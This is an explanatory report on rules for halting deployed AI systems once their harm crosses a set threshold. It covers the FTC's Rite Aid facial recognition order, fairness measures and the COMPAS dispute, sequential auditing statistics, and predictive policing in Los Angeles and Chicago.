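# Harm-based stop conditions for deployed AI in policing, risk assessment and public services

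## What a stop condition is and what it consists of

A harm-based stop condition is a rule, set in advance, that requires an organization to halt an AI application, redesign it or not build it once its measured or expected harm reaches a defined level, called the harm threshold. A police force might commit to switching off a camera system if it leads officers to stop more than a set number of the wrong people in a month. Such rules matter most where public bodies, and companies with similar power over people on their premises, use software to help decide whom to search, investigate, refuse or detain. The people affected seldom chose the system and often do not know it exists.

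Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. A typical program uses past crime records to mark areas for patrols to visit. Because officers produce many of those records, a district they have long patrolled heavily can appear to have more crime than it does, and the program then marks it for patrol again.

Risk assessment tools produce a score for how likely a future event is, such as a convicted person reoffending. A judge, probation officer or caseworker reads the score and decides what to do with it. If a tool gives a high score to someone who would not have reoffended, that person may spend longer in custody as a result.

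Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images. It reports a possible match when the similarity score passes the match threshold, a level chosen by the operator, who can raise it to get fewer wrong matches. Despite the similar name, this is different from a harm threshold, which sets how many wrongful searches or arrests are too many for the system to stay on.

### Never build, gate or halt

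A stop condition can apply at any point in a system's life. The most far-reaching kind bans a type of system outright so that nobody builds it, as with the European Union's ban on predicting crime from profiles alone. A pre-deployment gate is a test or approval that a system must pass before anyone uses it on real cases. After launch, a stop condition halts use of the system. The halt is a pause if the organization intends to resume once it has fixed the faults, and a withdrawal if it is permanent.

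Stopping a system before deployment costs less than halting it afterward, when the agency has already paid for it, trained staff to use it and perhaps moved the people who used to do the work. But agencies also have the least evidence before deployment, because nobody has yet seen the system make a mistake about a real person. An organization that relies only on a pre-deployment gate is trusting that its test resembled real use.

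Organizations more often repair a faulty system than stop using it. Developers measure a bias and correct for it, or staff learn to overrule the software when its answer looks wrong, while the system keeps running. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts repair with algorithm abandonment, which means ending a type of automation altogether and includes decisions never to build it. A stop condition differs from abandonment because it is a rule set before problems arise, and it may lead only to a pause. An organization can abandon a system without having any such rule.

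A pause followed by a redesign can resemble repair, but a faulty system keeps sorting people while it is being repaired and stops while it is paused. A serious argument for repair is that a system that does some good can keep doing it. That argument is weak when nobody can fix the fault soon, and it fails entirely when critics object to the system's existence, which Johnson and colleagues observe in some campaigns.

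### The parts of a complete condition

A complete stop condition specifies seven things in advance: the harm to measure, the threshold for stopping, who measures the harm, who decides whether to stop, how fast they must act, what replaces the system when it is switched off, and the terms on which it may be switched back on.

The harm has to be something that a person can count or at least recognize. "Unfairness" is too vague, but an operator could use wrongful searches per thousand alerts or the gap between two groups' error rates that a bias audit measures. Without a threshold, an operator can answer any finding, however bad, with a promise to do better. Who measures the harm matters because the operator usually holds the data and has the strongest interest in a good result. It also matters who decides to stop, because an official who championed a system is poorly placed to declare it harmful,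 and if the rule names nobody, each department can wait for another to act.

How quickly a fault is detected matters and is easy to overlook. If the operator checks for errors once a year, a fault that appears the day after a check can do damage for a year before anyone is required to look for it. A stop condition also includes a fallback, the procedure that takes over when the system is off, which is usually human judgment. People make errors and have biases too, so stopping a system does not eliminate harm, and an agency that has kept no fallback will find reasons not to stop. Terms for restarting guard against a pause becoming a withdrawal that nobody decided on, and against the operator quietly switching the system back on when public attention has moved elsewhere.

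Most of this list already appears in general guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) advises that where a system presents unacceptable risk, its development and use "should cease in a safe manner" until the risk is adequately controlled. Its examples are imminent significant impacts, severe harms that are already occurring and catastrophic risks. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists the outcomes an organization should aim for, has counterparts to both the gate and the halt. For the gate, organizations make an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy a system. For the halt, they later assign responsibilities and set up mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or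 outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use.

NIST gives the detail in the framework's companion playbook. In the chapter on *Manage*, the framework's last function, it lists reasons to deactivate a system, including a risk that exceeds the organization's tolerance and a risk that the organization cannot mitigate in time. It recommends metrics and decision thresholds for deactivation, backup systems, a review of causes after each deactivation, and criteria for redeployment. An organization that followed all of this would have a nearly complete stop condition.

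An organization that follows NIST's guidance would still have to supply the threshold. NIST does not prescribe a tolerable level of risk. It tells organizations to follow existing law and sector rules and, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. That is defensible for a document that covers every use of AI from spam filters to policing, but it means an organization can follow the guidance, set its tolerance high and never stop anything. NIST adds that comparing a system with the people it replaces requires baseline measurements of human performance, which are difficult to standardize. Many organizations will therefore not know whether their fallback is better or worse than the system they might halt.

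### Rite Aid's cameras

Unlike guidance, a legal order is binding. The order that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, obtained against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid contains an explicit duty to stop. According to Fortune (2023), Rite Aid used facial recognition in its stores from October 2012 to July 2020. It worked with two contractors to build a watchlist of people it believed had committed or attempted crimes in its stores. When the FTC announced the case in December 2023, it alleged that the list held tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and even news stories.

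When the software matched a customer with someone on the list, it alerted employees by email or phone. According to the FTC's complaint, employees then followed people around the store, searched them, accused them of past crimes in front of friends and strangers, banned them from the store or called the police. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, some with people whom Rite Aid had put on the list because of events thousands of miles away. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighborhoods than in mainly white ones.

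Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied these allegations in the settlement. In a separate statement, quoted by Alder, the editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, the company said, "We fundamentally disagree with the facial recognition allegations," and added that the technology had been a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC put the number of stores in the hundreds.

If Rite Aid had a harm threshold during those eight years, it could not tell whether it had crossed it. The FTC alleged that the company never asked either of its vendors how far they had tested the software for accuracy, and had no working procedure for tracking false matches or what employees did about them. In advice to other businesses, the FTC wrote that Rite Aid knew about false positives before it went to the second vendor, and again did not ask for test results. Questions from journalists ended the program. The technology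 site Input reported that Rite Aid turned off hundreds of cameras a week after the news agency Reuters asked about them. Rite Aid has stressed that it stopped before the FTC's investigation began. That is a fair point about the regulator's speed, since the settlement came more than three years after the cameras went off.

### The order, clause by clause

The parties filed the settlement on December 19, 2023, two months after Rite Aid entered bankruptcy. The bankruptcy court approved it in January 2024, and a federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on February 23. Most of its substance is in an attached FTC order that lasts at least twenty years.

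Provision I bans Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in any shop, pharmacy or online store, or helping anyone else to do so, directly or through an intermediary. The ban does not depend on any measurement, so a good test result cannot lift it.

Provision II requires Rite Aid to delete, within 45 days, the photos and videos it used or collected for facial recognition, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, and to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a sworn statement. Within 60 days, it must also identify every third party that received such material, apart from government bodies, and instruct them to delete it. This goes further than switching off cameras, because a company that kept its watchlist and models could restart the system quickly instead of having to rebuild it.

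Provision III sets conditions on Rite Aid's use of any automated system that analyzes customers' bodily or behavioral traits for security or surveillance. It applies to voice and gait recognition immediately and to facial recognition once the ban ends. Before using such a system, Rite Aid must assess in writing what could happen to a customer if the system is wrong about them. The assessment must cover the effect of skin tone or dialect on accuracy, the makeup of the training data, the racial composition of the area around each store, and whether shoppers can avoid the system without losing access to the store. The company must also test the system on consenting people under conditions that closely replicate actual use, measuring the rate of wrong outputs and any statistically significant differences between groups. It must repeat the assessment and testing at least every twelve months. Between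 tests, employees must record whether each output was wrong and what they did because of it, and such records would have shown Rite Aid its error rate had it kept them from 2012.

The stop condition is sub-provision III.G, under which Rite Aid must "not deploy or discontinue deployment" of a system in either of two situations. The first is when the company lacks competent and reliable scientific evidence that the system's outputs are likely to be accurate. The burden of proof here is on Rite Aid, and nobody has to show that a customer was harmed. The second is when Rite Aid has reason to believe that wrong outputs may cause customers substantial injury, discrimination, stigma or severe emotional distress, and changes to its monitoring program have not "substantially and timely eliminated" that risk.

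Provision IV adds complaints as a source of evidence that does not depend on Rite Aid's own tests, and these count toward the decision under III.G. The company must notify people when it puts them on a watchlist or acts against them because of an alert, unless safety or the nature of the incident prevents it. It must acknowledge a complaint within seven days and report its findings within another thirty.

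Against the seven parts of a complete condition, the order comes out as follows.

| Part | Present? | What the order contains |
|---|---|---|
| Harm measured | Yes | Injury, discrimination, stigma and severe distress, but in III.G only where they result from wrong outputs |
| Harm threshold | In words only | "Substantial" injury; no error rate and no number of incidents |
| Who measures | Yes | Rite Aid itself |
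| Who decides | Partly | Rite Aid, with no named officer; the FTC can enforce the order |
| How fast | No | "Timely", without a deadline |
| Fallback | No | Nothing on how stores should handle theft in the meantime |
| Terms for restarting | Partly | Five years' wait and then the gate for facial recognition; no separate terms after a halt under III.G |

Provision III sets a numerical threshold for withdrawing a single photograph but none for withdrawing the system. Rite Aid must review its watchlist at least monthly and remove any image that has been associated with two or more wrong outputs. The requirement for independent checking is also limited. Rite Aid must hire an outside assessor every two years, subject to the FTC's approval, to check its data security, which was the subject of an older FTC order that it had allegedly violated. It assesses its biometric surveillance itself, although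 the FTC can demand records, interview employees and send in investigators posing as customers.

The looser wording has advantages. The FTC was writing for systems that Rite Aid had not yet chosen, and an error rate that suits a voice system in a pharmacy might be wrong for cameras at a door. An operator could also aim to stay just below a fixed number, while "reason to believe" can cover a harm that nobody foresaw. But the phrase leaves the first judgment to a company that, according to the FTC, had failed to look for harm for eight years. If Rite Aid judged wrongly, the FTC would have to find out and go to court, and by then the searches and accusations would have happened.

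None of this was tested. Rite Aid left bankruptcy in 2024 as a private company, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, but with only around 1,200 stores, down from a peak of more than 4,000. In May 2025 it sought bankruptcy protection again and looked to sell all its assets. The last 89 stores closed at the start of October 2025, according to Bacon (2025), in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*. The five-year ban could not have ended before February 2029, so the chain closed more than three years before III.G could have applied to a new facial recognition system. Until then, the duty could have applied only to another kind of biometric system, such as voice recognition, and there is no public sign that Rite Aid ran one.

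## How a harm threshold is measured

The Rite Aid order states its harm threshold in words, not as a number. An agency that wants a numerical threshold has to decide what to count, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same system exceeds it.

Suppose a risk assessment tool scores 1,000 people and flags half of them as high risk. Two years later, the agency knows who reoffended.

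| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend that the tool flagged, here 200 of 500, or 40%. The true positive rate is the share of people who did reoffend that it flagged, here 300 of 500, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffended. It is also 60% here, but only because the tool flagged as many people as reoffended. The base rate is the share of the whole group that reoffended, here 50%.

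People in different positions care about different numbers. For someone who will not reoffend, the false positive rate is the chance of being wrongly flagged. A probation officer reviewing a flagged file wants to know the precision, which is the chance that the flag is right.

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no, and an auditor can check whether the probabilities are calibrated. A score is calibrated if, within each group, about 60% of the people scored at 60% reoffend, and likewise for every other value. The score in the next table is perfectly calibrated for two groups of 1,000 people.

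| Score | Group A: people | Group A: reoffended | Group B: people | Group B: reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 750 | 450 | 125 | 75 |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 875 | 175 |

A judge can take such a score at face value for any defendant. But calibration alone is a weak guarantee. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a survey of the field, describes how a developer can make a score appear calibrated by ignoring information, in a way that nobody can detect from the scores and outcomes alone. The survey relates this to redlining, US lenders' old practice of refusing credit by neighborhood. If a lender gave every resident of a district the district's average risk, its scores could be well calibrated and it could still turn away every reliable payer there.

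### The four-fifths rule, and selection as a harm

The impact ratio requires no outcomes, only decisions. It is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most often selected group.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.67 |

The best-known threshold for this ratio comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so an employer with the figures above would have to explain them. The agencies may also act on a smaller difference if it is significant both statistically and practically, or disregard a larger one based on small numbers. Failing the rule starts an inquiry but does not by itself end the use of a test, and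 an employer can keep using the test after showing that it is valid for the job.

The ratio's future in federal law is doubtful. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines' interpretation of the underlying civil rights law is unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. The ratio is also used elsewhere, such as in the figures that employers publish under New York City's bias audit law.

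The rule assumes that people want to be selected. Suppose a fraud model sends 30% of group A and 20% of group B to investigators. The ratio for group B is again 0.67, so a mechanical reading would identify B as the disadvantaged group, even though the model flags its members less often. An auditor could instead compare the shares not sent to investigators, 70% and 80%. The ratio is then 0.875 and the model passes, although it sends people in group A to investigators at 1.5 times the rate for group B.

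This distortion grows as flags become rarer. If a model flags 3% of one group and 1% of another, the unflagged shares are 97% and 99%, a ratio of 0.98, even though the first group is flagged three times as often. When selection hurts people, dividing the higher flag rate by the lower one is safer. This gives 1.5 in the fraud example and 3 in the rarer case. A limit of 1.25 would correspond to the four-fifths threshold.

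### Why the measures conflict

These measures became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a score from the company Northpointe that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high score was equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the records of 6,150 of the defendants to explain how that was possible.

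The explanation is a piece of counting. Among N people with base rate p, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each correct flag, there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. At a precision of 0.6, that is two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

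FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If a tool has the same precision and true positive rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ, however the tool works. When precision and the true positive rate are both 0.6, a base rate of 50% gives a false positive rate of 40%, as in the first table. In a second group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 25%, the tool flags 250 people, 150 of them correctly. The other 100 are among the 750 people who did not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 13%.

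| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% | Gap | Halted by a 10-point limit on the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 0 points | No |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 0 points | No |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% | 27 points | Yes |
| Flag rate | 50% | 25% | 25 points | Yes |

An agency would keep using COMPAS if its stop condition measured precision, but would switch it off if the condition measured the false positive rate. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if precision and the true positive rate were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The gap ProPublica reported was wider because COMPAS also gave high scores to a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants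 who did.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores, using three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in every group, and so is the average score of people who do not. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. So if p is the share of a group who reoffend, x is the average score of those who do not, and y is the average score of those who do, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means that the tool is never wrong.

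The three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to one of those cases. The calibrated score in the earlier table is far from both cases. If an agency flags everyone with a score of 60%, its false positive rate is 60% in group A and 7% in group B.

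The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment. If an agency halts a tool for failing one of these conditions and has caseworkers rate people's risk instead, it should expect the caseworkers to fail one too. This is a reason not to demand equality on every measure, but it does not excuse a high error rate, because better predictions reduce wrongful flags in every group. A stop condition could cap the false positive rate of the worst-affected group instead of the gap between groups. To bring that rate below 10% in the group with the 50% base rate, the tool above would need a precision of about 86% at the same true positive rate.

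The case for calibration, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, is that officials have an incentive to treat groups differently when the same score means different risks in each. The case for equal false positive rates is that people who did not reoffend did nothing to earn a higher score. If a flag leads to a search or a longer time in custody, the case for equal rates seems stronger, because a stop condition exists to limit harm and the false positive rate measures how often people suffer it without cause. When Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model for bias, for instance, it looked at whom the model wrongly flagged. With either measure, Chouldechova's caution applies that fairness is a social and ethical concept that no statistic can settle.

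The conflict also appears when developers try to make a system fair. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, built several models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and set a tolerance of five percentage points for gaps between men and women. One model, trained to select both sexes at similar rates, had a gap of 0.4 points in selection rates on a standard dataset but 32 points in true positive rates. Another had a gap of 14 points in selection rates and 2 points in true positive rates, so a regulator's choice of measure would determine which of the two passed.

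### How many cases a test needs

Even with the measure settled, an auditor has to tell a real difference from chance. The usual approach is to fix a sample size in advance and test once. Two numbers describe such a test. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, commonly 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, commonly 80%. For flag rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

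n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Telling a flag rate of 12% from one of 10% takes about 3,800 people per group. Telling 20% from 10% takes about 200, and telling 11% from 10% nearly 15,000. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the sample.

Detecting a difference in rates can take a very long time when one group is a small minority. If that group makes up 5% of an agency's cases, the agency needs more than 40,000 cases to tell a rate of 12% from one of 10%, even after allowing for the extra precision that the larger group provides. Comparing false positive rates takes longer still, because only people without the predicted outcome count. An audit that finds no significant difference in a few hundred cases therefore provides very little evidence that the rates are equal.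 This limitation matters for Essex's facial recognition tests, which used a small sample.

The fixed test is also poorly suited to a system that runs every day. If an agency waits until it has data on 3,800 people per group, the harm continues in the meantime. If it tests each month's cases separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over a year, even if there is no real difference between the groups.

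### Checking after every case

Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald and others developed in the 1940s, solves this by building the repeated checks into the test. Suppose an agency tolerates wrongful searches in 1% of cases and wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%. After each case it updates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record so far is at a 2% rate than at a 1% rate. A wrongful search doubles the ratio, since 2% is twice 1%. A case without one multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.99, which lowers it by about 1%. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 20.

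If the true rate is 1% or lower, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the agency keeps checking. If the true rate is 2%, the alarm comes after an average of roughly 765 cases and 15 wrongful searches. These figures use the standard approximation, and the real averages are somewhat higher because the last wrongful search usually carries the ratio past 20. The alarm comes sooner at higher rates. At 5%, the same approximation gives about 120 cases and six wrongful searches. Five wrongful searches in the first 50 cases would always set off the alarm. Detection is slower near the limit. At 1.5%, it takes about 7,500 cases on average, during which the system causes more than 100 wrongful searches.

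*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) adapts this idea to gaps between groups. An imaginary skeptic starts with one unit of money and bets that a system is unfair. In each round, the skeptic sees one decision from each group. A bet of 0.2 that the system flags group A more often multiplies the money by 1.2 if the system flags only the person from group A, by 0.8 if it flags only the person from group B, and by 1 if it treats both alike. Earlier results determine the size and direction of each bet. No strategy makes money on average against a fair system, so growing wealth is evidence of unfairness. For a 5% false alarm rate, the auditor declares the system unfair when the skeptic's money reaches 20.

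Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated fixed tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Repeating an uncorrected test produced false alarms far above the intended rate. Tightening the significance level at each repetition mostly fixed that but slowed detection, and betting almost always stopped soonest for a given rate of false alarms. Betting also kept its guarantee when an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 rounds, a change similar to a vendor updating its software. An auditor can also build in a tolerance, so that only gaps above, say, five points trigger the alarm. The expected wait is then roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between the true gap and the tolerance.

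Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran audits that could end in a finding of violation, a finding of compliance, or no finding after at most 4,000 cases. When selection rates differed by 17 points against a tolerance of five points, the audit found the violation after 191 cases on average. When true positive rates differed by 7.5 points, 16 of 20 audits ended without a finding. A single test on all 3,362 available cases gave the right answer every time, so allowing audits to stop early made them less likely to reach a finding. Greater access to the model helped in some settings. In one comparison of selection rates, auditors who could see the model's raw internal scores needed about 700 cases, compared with 2,300 for auditors who saw only its decisions.

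A stop condition therefore has to cover inconclusive results. If the system runs until someone proves harm, an operator benefits from a small sample and a secretive vendor. If the operator has to prove that the system is safe, as Rite Aid had to do for accuracy, the same uncertainty keeps the system off. Requiring proof of safety suits systems that can put people in custody, though it will also block some harmless systems that handle few cases.

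Statistical methods for monitoring are well ahead of practice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and describes existing monitoring as often manual and sporadic. One practical obstacle is the work of checking whether each decision was right. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a monitor by Zhang and colleagues that combines a small set of checked cases with machine-made labels for the rest and still limits false alarms. *CENTRY* also notes that monitors of this kind do not adjust the system they track, so someone still has to arrange for an alarm to stop the system.

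### Complaints as a trigger

The tests described so far require access to a system's decisions, which outsiders rarely have. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reports from the people affected. Its test compares a group's share of complaints with its share of everyone the system handles, and raises an alarm when the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor. The test is sequential, so the body that collects complaints can run it after each one.

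How much harm a group's complaints indicate depends on how readily its members report harm. If no group is more than 1.25 times as likely as the average to report a given harm, then a group over-represented among complaints by a factor of 1.75 suffers at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average rate of harm. The 1.25 figure has to come from evidence other than the complaints. People who do not know that software was involved will not report it, so the notices that the Rite Aid order requires are part of the measurement.

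Dai and colleagues tried the method on real US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and went through the 2021 reports in the order they arrived. A betting-style test with a factor of two flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. The result is encouraging for using the method with small numbers of complaints, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

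Their second trial, which is closer to public services, used data on about 183,000 rejected mortgage applicants at three large US lenders. They simulated complaints and looked for groups that lenders often refused despite healthy finances. With a factor of 1.2, the betting-style test flagged a group after about 400 to 640 complaints on average, and the flagged groups suffered such refusals at around 1.7 times the average rate. With a factor of 1.8, the test needed between 4,600 and 16,400 complaints. In one simulation where applicants with the worst finances complained most, a faster and less rigorous test flagged groups whose true rate was only 1.05 times the average.

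The method also has a limitation that more complaints would not fix. It looks for groups that fare worse than others, so it would not detect a system that harmed everyone equally. To catch such a system, an agency needs a limit on the overall rate of harm, which requires knowing how often the system was used. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that the number of incidents can rise while harm per use falls. If a police force goes from 20 wrongful stops in 10,000 scans to 30 in 30,000, its rate has halved, but ten more people have been wrongfully stopped. An agency could reasonably limit both numbers, since the rate measures the quality of the system and the count measures the total harm from the agency's use of it.

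Rules that apply to incidents one at a time can miss the total harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that existing frameworks for AI incidents assess each one individually. California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up. A short wrongful stop would be minor on almost any severity scale, even if it were one of a thousand. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes tracking classes of incidents instead, with stricter reporting and oversight when a class crosses a predefined threshold. This is close to a stop condition, but crossing the threshold would not halt deployment.

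### Harms that the data do not show

Calculating the error rates above requires knowing the truth about each person, which agencies often never learn. If a fraud model flags 100 of 1,000 benefit claimants and investigators confirm fraud in 40 of them, precision is 40%. The true positive rate is 80% if another 10 of the 900 unchecked claimants committed fraud and 20% if another 160 did, and the agency cannot tell which. The false positive rate hardly changes, from 6.3% to 7.5%, because most claimants are honest in both cases. This is a practical reason to base a stop condition on the false positive rate. To find out how many unchecked claimants committed fraud, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of people it has no reason to suspect, which is itself a harm.

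If a judge detains someone because of a high score, that person cannot show that they would not have reoffended, so the data don't reveal that the flag was wrong. Recorded outcomes can also mislead. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, which is what agencies can usually measure. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded reoffending rate rises, and some of the tool's errors count as correct predictions.

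Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful, as with a reoffending score that takes two years to check. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) suggests that tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring could help decide whether the evidence in such cases is sufficient, but notes that nobody had yet used them this way. In the meantime, an agency can count problems that can be seen sooner, such as searches that find nothing and decisions overturned on appeal.

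Comparing harm between ethnic groups requires a record of ethnicity. Dai and colleagues could not look for ethnic differences in vaccine harm because the reports did not include it. Agencies may have good reasons not to hold such data, including privacy and the risk of misuse, but a bias audit then has to guess ethnicity from names or addresses. Less of this data may be available in the United States in future. According to the law firm Seyfarth (2026), the EEOC voted in July to propose ending its collection of demographic data on workforces. Under the 1978 US hiring guidelines, enforcement agencies may infer adverse impact from missing data if an employer has not kept the required records and has fewer workers from a group than the labor market would suggest. A similar clause in a stop condition would have counted against Rite Aid, which allegedly kept no working record of false matches.

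The harm also depends on what officials do with a score. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which high-risk defendants receive a maximum penalty and everyone else a minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups equals the difference between the maximum and the minimum, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With penalties of 12 and six months, and the false positive rates of 40% and 13% from the earlier example, people in one group who will not reoffend serve 1.6 months more on average than those in the other. If judges ignored the score, the same errors would not affect sentences. If a high score led to help, as the US federal courts intend with a tool that guides supervision after conviction, people wrongly rated as low risk would lose out.

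A change in policy can therefore increase the harm even if the software and its error rates stay the same. If the maximum penalty in Chouldechova's example rose from 12 months to 18, the gap of 1.6 months would double. That increase would count toward a harm threshold set in months of custody, but not toward one set on the false positive rate.

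## Crime forecasting by police in the United States and the Netherlands

Police in Los Angeles, Chicago and the Netherlands each used crime forecasting software for at least seven years. None appears to have set in advance a level of harm at which it would stop using the software. Police stopped using the tools under pressure from auditors, campaigners and journalists, or because the money ran out.

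### Forecasting places

PredPol, whose maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, forecast where crimes would happen. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), derived it from an algorithm for earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011, according to The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology. The assumption is that a burglary, like an earthquake, makes another one nearby more likely for a while. The program divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and estimates a crime rate for each. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula as

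rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over past crimes in the box. For each crime, t is the number of days since it happened, θ is the number of further crimes it is expected to trigger, and ω is how fast the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a car theft at first adds 0.02 crimes a day to the forecast for its box, and half as much a week later. The formula uses no information about individuals or their race.

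Officers received a map of the boxes with the highest forecast crime rates and visited them when they had no calls to answer. The Los Angeles police used PredPol to forecast car theft and theft from cars. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) counted 24,247 visits to boxes in January 2019. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, so in many cases officers were probably driving past.

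### Scoring people

Los Angeles also ran a program called LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), which began in one police area in September 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 areas by early 2019. In the place-based part of the program, analysts drew zones for extra patrols around clusters of gun crime. The more contentious part was a list of "chronic offenders." Analysts gave people points based on arrest reports and notes of street interviews, and each area listed the 12 people with the highest totals.

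Under the 2017 rules, a person received 5 points for gang membership, 5 for being on parole or probation, 5 for each arrest for violent crime in the past two years, 5 for each incident involving a gun in the same period, and 1 for each "quality police contact." A gang member on probation with one violent arrest and three such contacts scored 18. Officers received a bulletin with the person's photograph, address and car, and could follow up with a letter, a knock on the door or a check on parole conditions. Because contacts added points, police attention could lead to more police attention, although staff told the inspector general that only contacts connected with a gun counted.

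Chicago's Strategic Subject List estimated how likely a person was to shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built it for the police, who began using it in 2012. According to Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?*, it started as an index of roughly 400 people. In late 2013, a police commander visited 22-year-old Robert McDaniel and warned him not to commit any further crimes. McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with the police (Lum and Isaac, 2016, *To predict and serve?*).

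By July 2018, the Chicago police's risk model had scored 399,412 people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that the model scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, for any offense. Its inputs included a person's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, and how many times they had been shot or assaulted. A shooting survivor who had never been arrested got no score, because police gave identification numbers only to people they had arrested.

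The score did not separate likely victims from likely offenders. The department used it to help decide who got a visit with an offer of social services, and district commanders could also use it to choose people for a program that sought tougher prosecution. People with high scores could hardly know which to expect. According to The Markup, the Chicago Sun-Times found in 2017 that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of them with no violent record.

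### How patrols produce the records that direct patrols

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California, where the police were not using it. Most of the recorded crimes were in a few poor neighborhoods with mainly Black and Latino residents, while public health data suggested that drug use was spread across the city. Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), reports that the software would have sent police almost exclusively to those neighborhoods. Police following it would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*.

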